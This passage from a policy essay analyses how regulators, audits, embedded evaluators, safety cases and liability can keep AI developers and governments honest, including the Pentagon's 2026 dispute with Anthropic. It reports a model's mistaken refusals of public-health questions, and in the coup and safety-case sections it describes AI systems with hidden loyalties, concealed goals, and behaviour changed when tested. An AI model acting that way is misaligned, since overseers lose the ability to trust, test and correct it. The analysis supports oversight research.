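The result for close surveillance is easier to explain because inspections raise the chance of getting caught. A factory that expects inspectors knows that the Clean Air Act carries penalties, even without an explicit threat. Fear of detection also seems to encourage facilities to report themselves, as earlier research found that they were more likely to do so after a recent inspection or prosecution. So the promises that worked best were voluntary, but the companies that made them still had reason to worry about the law.

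A regulator could undermine this by inspecting facilities less once they commit to police themselves. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that facilities that made this commitment had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators in turn inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of either among those with worse records.

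Regulators seem to have been good at telling which facilities to trust. But if close surveillance helps companies keep their promises, a regulator who rewards a promise with fewer inspections makes that promise less reliable. Fewer inspections could be safe for a factory that has complied for years, but would be much riskier for an AI developer, whose models and staff may have changed completely since its last inspection.

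Other evidence on voluntary programmes is less favourable. Toffel and Short reviewed earlier studies and found that most showed little connection between self-regulation and better performance. Auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among Michigan companies that produced hazardous waste. The violations that companies reported under the Audit Policy tended to be minor. They were more likely to concern paperwork, and less likely to concern emissions, than those the EPA found itself. Anthropic's admission that it had completed a round of tests three days late concerned a similarly minor violation.

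Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of companies' better motives but can't replace deterrence. This counts against SB 53, which makes developers publish promises but doesn't send inspectors to check them. Short also told the magazine that forcing companies to audit themselves as part of a legal settlement doesn't help, although the practice is common. So if California wins an injunction that requires OpenAI to monitor its own experiments, the monitoring may achieve little unless an outsider checks it.

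### Persuade first, then escalate

A regulator who wants to avoid crowding out conscience, but expects some companies to cheat, can start with persuasion and escalate to penalties if it fails. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed this in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which pictures the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base because it should settle most cases. Above it come warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and at the top the regulator suspends or revokes the company's licence.

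Suppose a regulator finds that a developer released a model without testing it for loss of control. The regulator would first ask why and explain what it expects. If the developer kept skipping the test, the regulator would issue a formal warning, then impose a fine, and finally stop the developer from releasing models. If the developer started to cooperate, the regulator would return to milder measures.

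The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which executives are committed. Committed executives, those with a high c, respond to a conversation and may never receive a threat that could weaken their commitment. Opportunists reveal themselves by ignoring the conversation. The regulator must also be able to impose the severe penalties, or opportunists will have no reason to cooperate at any level.

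Short and Toffel's results fit this approach fairly well, because the promises that lasted were the ones companies made without an explicit threat but while a regulator was monitoring them.

The pyramid's main weakness for AI is that the regulator, like the voters in Kartik's model, has to wait for breaches to learn whom to distrust. In the most dangerous cases, the regulator would have to start near the top, for example by blocking the release until the developer had run the test. It would also have to move fast, because OpenAI made three major releases between May and September 2026. A regulator that took three months over each step could still be at the warning stage when the next two models came out.

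American regulators also lack most of the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid. Developers don't need a licence to train a model, so regulators have none to revoke, and the maximum fine under SB 53 is too small to deter them. A patient, opportunistic developer could also exploit the lower levels by apologising after each breach and cooperating just long enough for the regulator to return to its mildest measures.

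### When promises forestall laws

Companies' promises can also displace penalties by reducing demand for the laws that would impose them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again.

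The voluntary plans required companies to use either 70% recycled content in their plastic containers (a demanding plan) or 30% (a modest one), and either half or all of the companies in the industry took part. Even fairly modest plans made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation.

Malhotra (2019) gives results from simulations of how often supporters of regulation would dominate.

| Voluntary action | Cases in which supporters of regulation dominate |
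|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Modest, by the whole industry | 16% |
| Demanding, by the whole industry | 4% |

An industry that took modest action got about four fifths of the political benefit of demanding action. When only half the companies took demanding action, it made little difference. In an earlier version of the research, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) found the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

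When companies forestall a law by really solving the problem, the public avoids the cost of writing and enforcing rules. But *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that this benefit depends on a genuine effort and may be smaller than the benefit of regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical model of companies, activists and regulators, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A year's delay matters more for AI than for plastic packaging, because a developer may release several stronger models in that time.

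The commitments that 16 AI companies made to the White House resemble the modest plan that a whole industry joins, because most of the leading American developers signed them and the first to sign may have had little to change. But people may react differently to AI than to packaging, and the experiments measured opinions about hypothetical plans, not votes on real bills. The commitments also didn't prevent California, New York or the European Union from passing laws on frontier AI. They may have weakened or delayed those laws, but nobody has measured that.

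## What restrains the overseer when the overseer is a government?

The people who enforce laws on AI can break rules themselves. A regulator might take a bribe from a developer, or a minister might order an agency to use a surveillance system against the opposition. The state can appoint a second body to watch the first, but the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards then applies to the second body, and so on, seemingly without end.

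In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) tried to answer the question in the title. Economists often describe a set of rules as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Hurwicz denied that rules with such an equilibrium enforce themselves, as some claim, because the equilibrium is worked out using only the moves that the rules allow. In what he called the "true game", players can also make illegal moves, and some will if they gain more by doing so.

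Suppose a law lets an agency use an AI system to search citizens' messages only after a judge approves a warrant. Under this law, the agency can either apply for a warrant or drop the search. In the true game, it can also search without a warrant and delete the record. The law works only if the agency's officials would be worse off doing that than obeying. Hurwicz added that putting a rule into effect takes money and information, so a legislature that forbids warrantless searches but funds no inspectors has changed very little.

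### Where the chain of guards can end

Physical barriers can restrain people without a guard. Hurwicz gives the examples of a device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and an island too far from shore for an exiled offender to swim back. He thought barriers were perhaps the least important answer. They could matter more for AI, because a designer can build limits into a computer system, for instance by making it run only when two separate authorities enter their keys. But whoever maintains the barrier may also be able to remove it.

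The chain can also end with someone who won't cheat. Hurwicz called people "intervenors" if their ethics rule out corruption and they have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He thought such people existed, though they might be rare, and gave certain judges as an example. Intervenors use sanctions to restrain others but are themselves restrained by their own commitment. A state that depends on them therefore has to recognise them in advance, which is as hard for governments as for company boards.

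Elections can restrain officials even if nobody is especially honest. If inspectors take bribes and their supervisors ignore it, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to control the inspectors. Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle, each watching the next. No fourth guard is needed if being watched keeps people honest. The arrangement fails if the guards collude or if one becomes strong enough to ignore the others.

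Voters also have to agree on when to act. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that rulers obey limits when citizens agree on what counts as a breach and resist together. Otherwise a ruler can mistreat one group and stay in power because the others don't resist.

Suppose a country has two groups, and its ruler can rob either one unless both resist. Each group loses 1 by resisting and 3 by being robbed. A group that resists alone loses 4, so it does better to submit. The other group might prefer to stay out, but if it sees a 50% chance that the ruler will rob it next, staying out means an expected loss of 1.5, so it should accept a loss of 1 to help stop him now. Each group has to expect the other to resist, which is much easier if a constitution already sets limits on what the ruler may do.

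A government may misuse AI without crossing such a clear line. Most people would recognise tanks outside parliament as a breach. But if an agency buys commercial data on millions of people and has an AI system analyse it, citizens may never find out, and those who do may disagree about whether the agency did anything wrong.

### When a ruler controls enforcement

If these checks fail, a ruler can lower p in the inequality g < pL + c himself. Suppose a president would gain 100 by using a surveillance system against his opponents, and sees a 20% chance of conviction, which would mean a loss of 1,000. The expected penalty of 200 deters him. If he then makes an ally the chief prosecutor and the chance falls to 2%, the expected penalty is only 20, and his own commitment must exceed 80 to restrain him. Once he controls the courts as well, p is close to zero.

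Heavy penalties can even make an overseer more dangerous. If he has already broken the law and faces an expected penalty of 200, taking control of the prosecutors and courts is worth 200 to him because it lets him escape that penalty.

Once a ruler has taken control, only his conscience or barriers that others put in place beforehand can restrain him. Historically, the most important barrier has been that a ruler can't do everything himself.

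### What if a ruler no longer needs people?

Davidson and colleagues point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce. Those people can refuse orders, as various South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

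Suppose an illegal order takes 100 people to carry out, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the order takes only 10 people, that chance rises to about 60%. This calculation is simplified, since people influence each other and one leak may achieve nothing, but a ruler who needs fewer helpers still runs less risk.

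Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, one of which is that AI systems could be loyal only to the head of an institution. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him whatever the law says. Armies would probably be cautious about this at first, but competition with rivals could rush them into it.

Another risk factor is secret loyalty. A chief executive whose company relies on AI workers could order them to hide a loyalty to her in the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army bought a system that had passed every security test but would still help her seize power. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

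The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few people in one company or government might have the only AI that can plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers better than any human expert. They could use it to take over other people's military robots or to get very good advice on exploiting gaps in a constitution. They might not need a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

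All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. The two kinds of loyalty matter only if governments and armies install the systems. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. But governments have begun to use AI in war. Forethought cites reports that the United States used Claude in its raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in Iran.

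Davidson and colleagues expect safeguards to substantially reduce the risk of a leader seizing power, though they accept that a leader who wants to do so could remove the safeguards first. A leader acting alone cannot remove some safeguards, such as usage limits that a developer enforces technically. Others are harder to remove if they cause little inconvenience and people understand the reasons for them. Some leaders might also never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity.

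The point about opportunity seems the strongest because it applies before a leader starts to plan anything. Usage limits are less dependable against a head of government, who can threaten the developer that sets them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government made such a threat in 2026. Its defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

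On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do what the department wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.

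These threats raised g, the gain from dropping the limits, because a company that gave in would keep its contracts and escape the blacklist. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic's refusal is therefore better evidence of an internal commitment than most of its record. It isn't proof, because the refusal was public and drew some of OpenAI's users to Claude.

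The government made a serious argument about democracy when Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". His under secretary Emil Michael added in a memorandum that Anthropic had become hostile and might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The department also feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

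Amodei agreed that the department, not a company, makes military decisions. But Anthropic thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department remove Claude from its systems if it wanted another supplier. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits, because it couldn't see the department's prompts, or change a model or shut it down after delivery.

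The government had blacklisted Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the case.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of the US defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Government's motive, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
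| Result | Blacklisting unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain lawful |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's conduct made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

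The judges in Washington split two to one. The majority thought the department's worry was reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at another agency, and held that the law didn't require malicious intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump had appointed both judges in the majority. That doesn't show that loyalty decided the case, but appointing judges is a lawful way for a president to influence the courts that restrain him.

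The department had also skipped procedures the law required before excluding a company. The majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In Hurwicz's true game, this was an illegal move for which the department faced no penalty.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed only one win to create risks for everyone involved. The courts have restrained the government to some extent, since Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures. But the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, and a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department has stopped using the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

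Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

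The ruling could affect other developers too. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department dislikes could get it blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A chief executive who agrees with Amodei now has to weigh that risk before acting on her values.

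Some people who dislike mass surveillance are uneasy about relying on Amodei to prevent it. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that rights which depend on a company executive's goodwill are only "discretions", because the executive can withdraw them. Alais wants international standards that protect people everywhere. Hegseth also objected to executives making such decisions, but he wanted the government to make them.

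One company's refusal also achieves little if the government can buy from another, as the Pentagon did from OpenAI. Alais describes OpenAI's safeguards as apparently similar, but Amodei reportedly told his staff they were "safety theater". Weingast's argument about citizens also applies to suppliers, who could hold a government to a limit only if they agreed on what it was and all refused to go beyond it.

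### Could the AI refuse?

If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

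A related proposal, law-following AI, would train government AI systems to obey the law and not just their instructions. Forethought supports the idea but lists questions advocates still need to answer, including which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action is likely to break one.

The Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, so obeying the law wouldn't have settled its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic objected to surveillance that might be legal only because legislators had never imagined it. A government with a legislative majority could also legalize a use before ordering it.

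Mistaken refusals also do harm. The questions Claude refused came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a mistaken refusal in combat could kill someone before anyone had time to correct it.

AI systems would also vary less than the people they replaced. In the earlier example, at least one of 100 people who each had a 5% chance of exposing an order would almost certainly expose it. But 100 copies of one model might all react in the same way. If they did, and the model had a 5% chance of refusing, there would be a 95% chance that every copy obeyed.

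The most basic objection to training AI to refuse is that whoever trains a system chooses its values, and this applies to governments as much as to company executives. A government could build its own system or pay a supplier to leave the refusals out. Training AI to refuse therefore moves the problem from the soldiers to whoever trains the AI. That person would have far more influence than any single officer, and the public would still have to trust her commitment or find a way to check it.

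The Washington ruling makes this harder for an American developer. According to Mondaq, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A model designed to refuse unlawful orders would sometimes not work as the government wants, so the department might treat its refusals as a supply chain risk.

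Congress could protect developers from this by requiring such refusals in government systems. Forethought thinks rules for government AI are achievable, partly because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and can add provisions to them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, which would make it harder for one person to control the values of every system. But the Pentagon already tests each Claude model before using it, and if it also tested whether the models refused its unlawful orders, it would be checking a limit on its own power.

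## How do oversight designs for AI combine the two?

A developer that tests its own models has the same conflict of interest as the Pentagon. Most plans for overseeing developers therefore bring in an outsider. The plans differ in what the outsider can see, who pays, what happens after a bad finding, and which terms of the inequality g < pL + c they change.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

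On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a one-page agreement, which Anthropic and OpenAI call the White House Accord. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company promised "robust internal controls" to watch for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to keep its models from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator will check the controls and report to an independent board committee, which will make sure any problems get fixed.

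The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* points out that the agreement has no penalties or enforcement procedure. Trump called it "morally binding", so it relies mostly on c, the executives' own commitment. It could also raise p slightly, because an auditor may find a breach that the board would have missed. L rises only if the Federal Trade Commission treats a broken promise as deception. A company can ignore the agreement, and the commission can choose not to act.

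The Cato Institute likes the agreement's flexibility. Auditors could find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt, and companies don't have to wait for the government to license an auditor. After an accident, the audit reports could help a court tell a reckless company from an unlucky one. Courts might treat the four promises as the industry's standard of care and apply them even to companies that never signed, though that would take years of lawsuits.

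Cato also notes that smaller developers had no say in the promises, and that breaking them could bring consequences much harsher than a fine, such as export controls. An executive might then worry more about annoying the administration than about running an unsafe test.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That would fix a serious weakness, because a board committee can keep a bad report to itself. But auditors would still assess only whether the controls operate as intended, so a company could adopt undemanding controls and pass an honest audit every year.

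### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks before the White House meeting, Dario Amodei had pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators used to receive a finished model to test shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. An outsider who tests only the model can't learn, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

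Embedded evaluators raise p by making discovery more likely. In the earlier illustration, discovering a breach, proving it and imposing the penalty each succeeded 60% of the time, which made p about 22%. If evaluators raise the chance of discovery to 95%, p becomes 34%. A $600 million fine is then just enough to deter a breach worth $200 million. The evaluators don't improve the other two steps unless someone with power can use their evidence.

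Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal, as the two best-documented arrangements show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
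| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four agreed questions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
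| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both developers had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators still have weaker rights than METR. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

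OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the company is walking back its pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

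The evaluators also need employees who are not afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, that fear would lower p.

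### What METR could and couldn't tell the public

METR had already tried a similar arrangement at Anthropic. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, before and after Amodei's pledge, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

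METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR contradicted Anthropic on this sensitive point days before the company's public share sale, so its review was clearly more than public relations.

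But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this was a drawback but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That worry is reasonable, but the information would also be commercially valuable to rivals, so a company that cared only about profit would make the same redactions. If Anthropic sent the unredacted version to a regulator that could keep it secret, the regulator could check METR's reasoning without rivals seeing the evidence.

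Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and they work for an agency that can punish it. METR can't halt a training run, and Anthropic or OpenAI could let its agreement with an evaluator lapse. Short and Toffel found that factories kept voluntary promises best under close surveillance, but those factories knew the inspectors' employer could fine them.

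### Audits under law

A statute can prevent a chief executive who dislikes an audit's results from cancelling the audit. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, includes outside audits. California passed the first state law on audit standards in September 2026, according to The News International. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, a task that California's SB 53 otherwise leaves mostly to the attorney general.

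Compulsory audits raise p, and they also raise L if the law punishes a developer for failing one. Only legislators or courts can end these audits, and Congress could override state laws that require them.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. The bill offered developers a lower L in exchange for an audit, which would benefit the public only if the certifiers were strict. If developers can choose between several certifiers, the most lenient will attract the most customers.

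AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would have published a list of them and collected complaints about misconduct. An auditor who signed off on an untested model would then have risked a complaint to the state.

### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The Cato Institute counts a developer's freedom to choose its auditor as an advantage. The best evidence on that arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which required heavily polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own private auditor.

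*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial of 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other engineers repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

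Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), while independent measurements indicated that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

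The difference also held when the researchers compared reports from the same audit firm under both sets of rules. The firms told the truth because doing so no longer lost them customers and someone might catch a lie, not because they had become more honest. The trial also didn't require the plants' owners to care about pollution, because Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down and concentrated its penalties on extreme violators.

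The trial made several changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fee or the repeated measurements. A regulator who adopted only one of these changes might see less improvement.

When an AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has much the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old rules. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer, and an honest but harsh report carries a 10% chance of losing the client. By publishing the report, the auditor loses an expected $500,000 for each year of lost work. If it also earns $100 million a year from other business with the same developer, the expected loss rises to $10.5 million.

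Anthropic already has this problem. The company has said that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, yet it pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. METR takes donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and free use of the models from the companies. Losing that access could harm an organisation that exists to study frontier models as much as losing a fee would.

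Gujarat's rules would be fairly easy to adapt. A regulator could charge every frontier developer a levy, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat part of each audit on the same model. The law would also have to guarantee the auditors' access. But Gujarat had many audit firms, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them have already worked for the developers. An engineer can also measure dust twice and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent AI auditors might examine the same model and honestly disagree.

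### Safety cases before training continues

An auditor normally has to find a problem before anyone stops the work. A safety case reverses this. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the developer has to make it before going ahead. For a training run, the process could work like this:

1. Before the run, the developer and a reviewer agree on points at which training will stop, such as when the model reaches a certain level of skill at hacking.
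2. At each point, the developer states why continuing is safe and what evidence supports each claim.
3. Independent evaluators try to prove the claims false.
4. Training continues only if the reviewer accepts the case.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators check whether a developer's safety claims are true. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers' control, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has said the outside assessments complement its own safety cases.

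A required safety case raises p because a missing test gets noticed. An executive who avoids ordering a test has no evidence to offer, so the run stops. She could still continue in secret, but that would be a deliberate breach and hard to excuse. The halt also restrains leaders who sincerely underestimate the danger, since they too have to convince someone else.

A reviewer can make the safeguard ineffective by accepting a weak case, so the choice of reviewer matters greatly. If the reviewer works for the chief executive, the design depends on the chief executive's commitment. A board committee with its own information and the power to block would be better, and a regulator better still. Britain chose regulators for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators there can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted their safety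 case.

Even a compulsory safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they expected the document to confirm this. An independent adviser failed to challenge them.

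AI developers are under more pressure to reach a convenient answer, because an idle training run is expensive and a rival may not be stopping. Their evidence is also worse. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, which would make the claim about demanding tests look true when it isn't. Doubts about each claim also compound, so a case that needs all four claims to be true has only an 81% chance of holding if each has an independent 95% chance.

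### Liability and compulsory insurance

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that the law already punishes companies that neglect security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks developers should be accountable for damage their rogue agents cause. Liability lets companies decide how to be safe and penalizes them if they decide badly. Safety advocates object that it takes effect only after the damage is done, and that developers couldn't pay for the worst disasters.

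In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk while it still has the money.

In the earlier example, a developer worth $50 billion has no financial reason to spend $100 million on a precaution against a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose the precaution would also remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $20 million of damage.

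- The part of the disaster that the developer could never pay for is $950 billion. At a probability of 0.1%, that is an expected $950 million.
- The smaller accident happens 5% of the time, so the court must add $950 million ÷ 0.05, or $19 billion, to make the developer bear that amount on average.
- Skipping the precaution now costs the developer an expected $951 million from the smaller accident and $50 million from the disaster, about $1 billion in total. This is the full expected harm, so the precaution is easily worth $100 million.

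Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance and require more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer that might have to pay billions would probably demand the precaution or charge a huge premium. Executives who might not worry about a distant lawsuit would have to pay that premium before the release. The insurer would also want to inspect the developer, which raises p, and would pay for the inspection itself.

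The proposal would need considerable changes to American law. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the punitive award in the example is 950 times the ordinary damages. California and New York also generally bar insurers from covering punitive damages.

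Legislators can undermine this design by capping damages, and an industry facing $19 billion awards would certainly lobby for a cap. The design also fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, or if the developer hides the accident, which becomes more tempting as the penalty grows. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so courts and insurers would have to guess the probability that the calculation depends on.

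### The designs compared

The statutory audit has two rows in the table because the Gujarat trial suggests that the choice of auditor matters as much as the duty to have one.

| Design | Source of information | Power to act | Independence from the developer | Reliance on goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Internal team and an auditor, reporting to a board committee | The board; perhaps the Federal Trade Commission | Low: the company picks the auditor and defines "robust" | Very high |
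| Embedded evaluators | Internal data and conversations with staff, within agreed limits | None beyond publicity | Moderate for nonprofits that take no fee, low for business partners | High: the company grants the access |
| Statutory audit, auditor chosen by the developer | The auditor's report | Regulator or attorney general, if the law sets penalties | Low | Moderate: the audit must happen but may be lenient |
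| Statutory audit under Gujarat's rules | The auditor's report, partly repeated by a second team | Regulator or attorney general, if the law sets penalties | High, if enough qualified auditors exist | Low |
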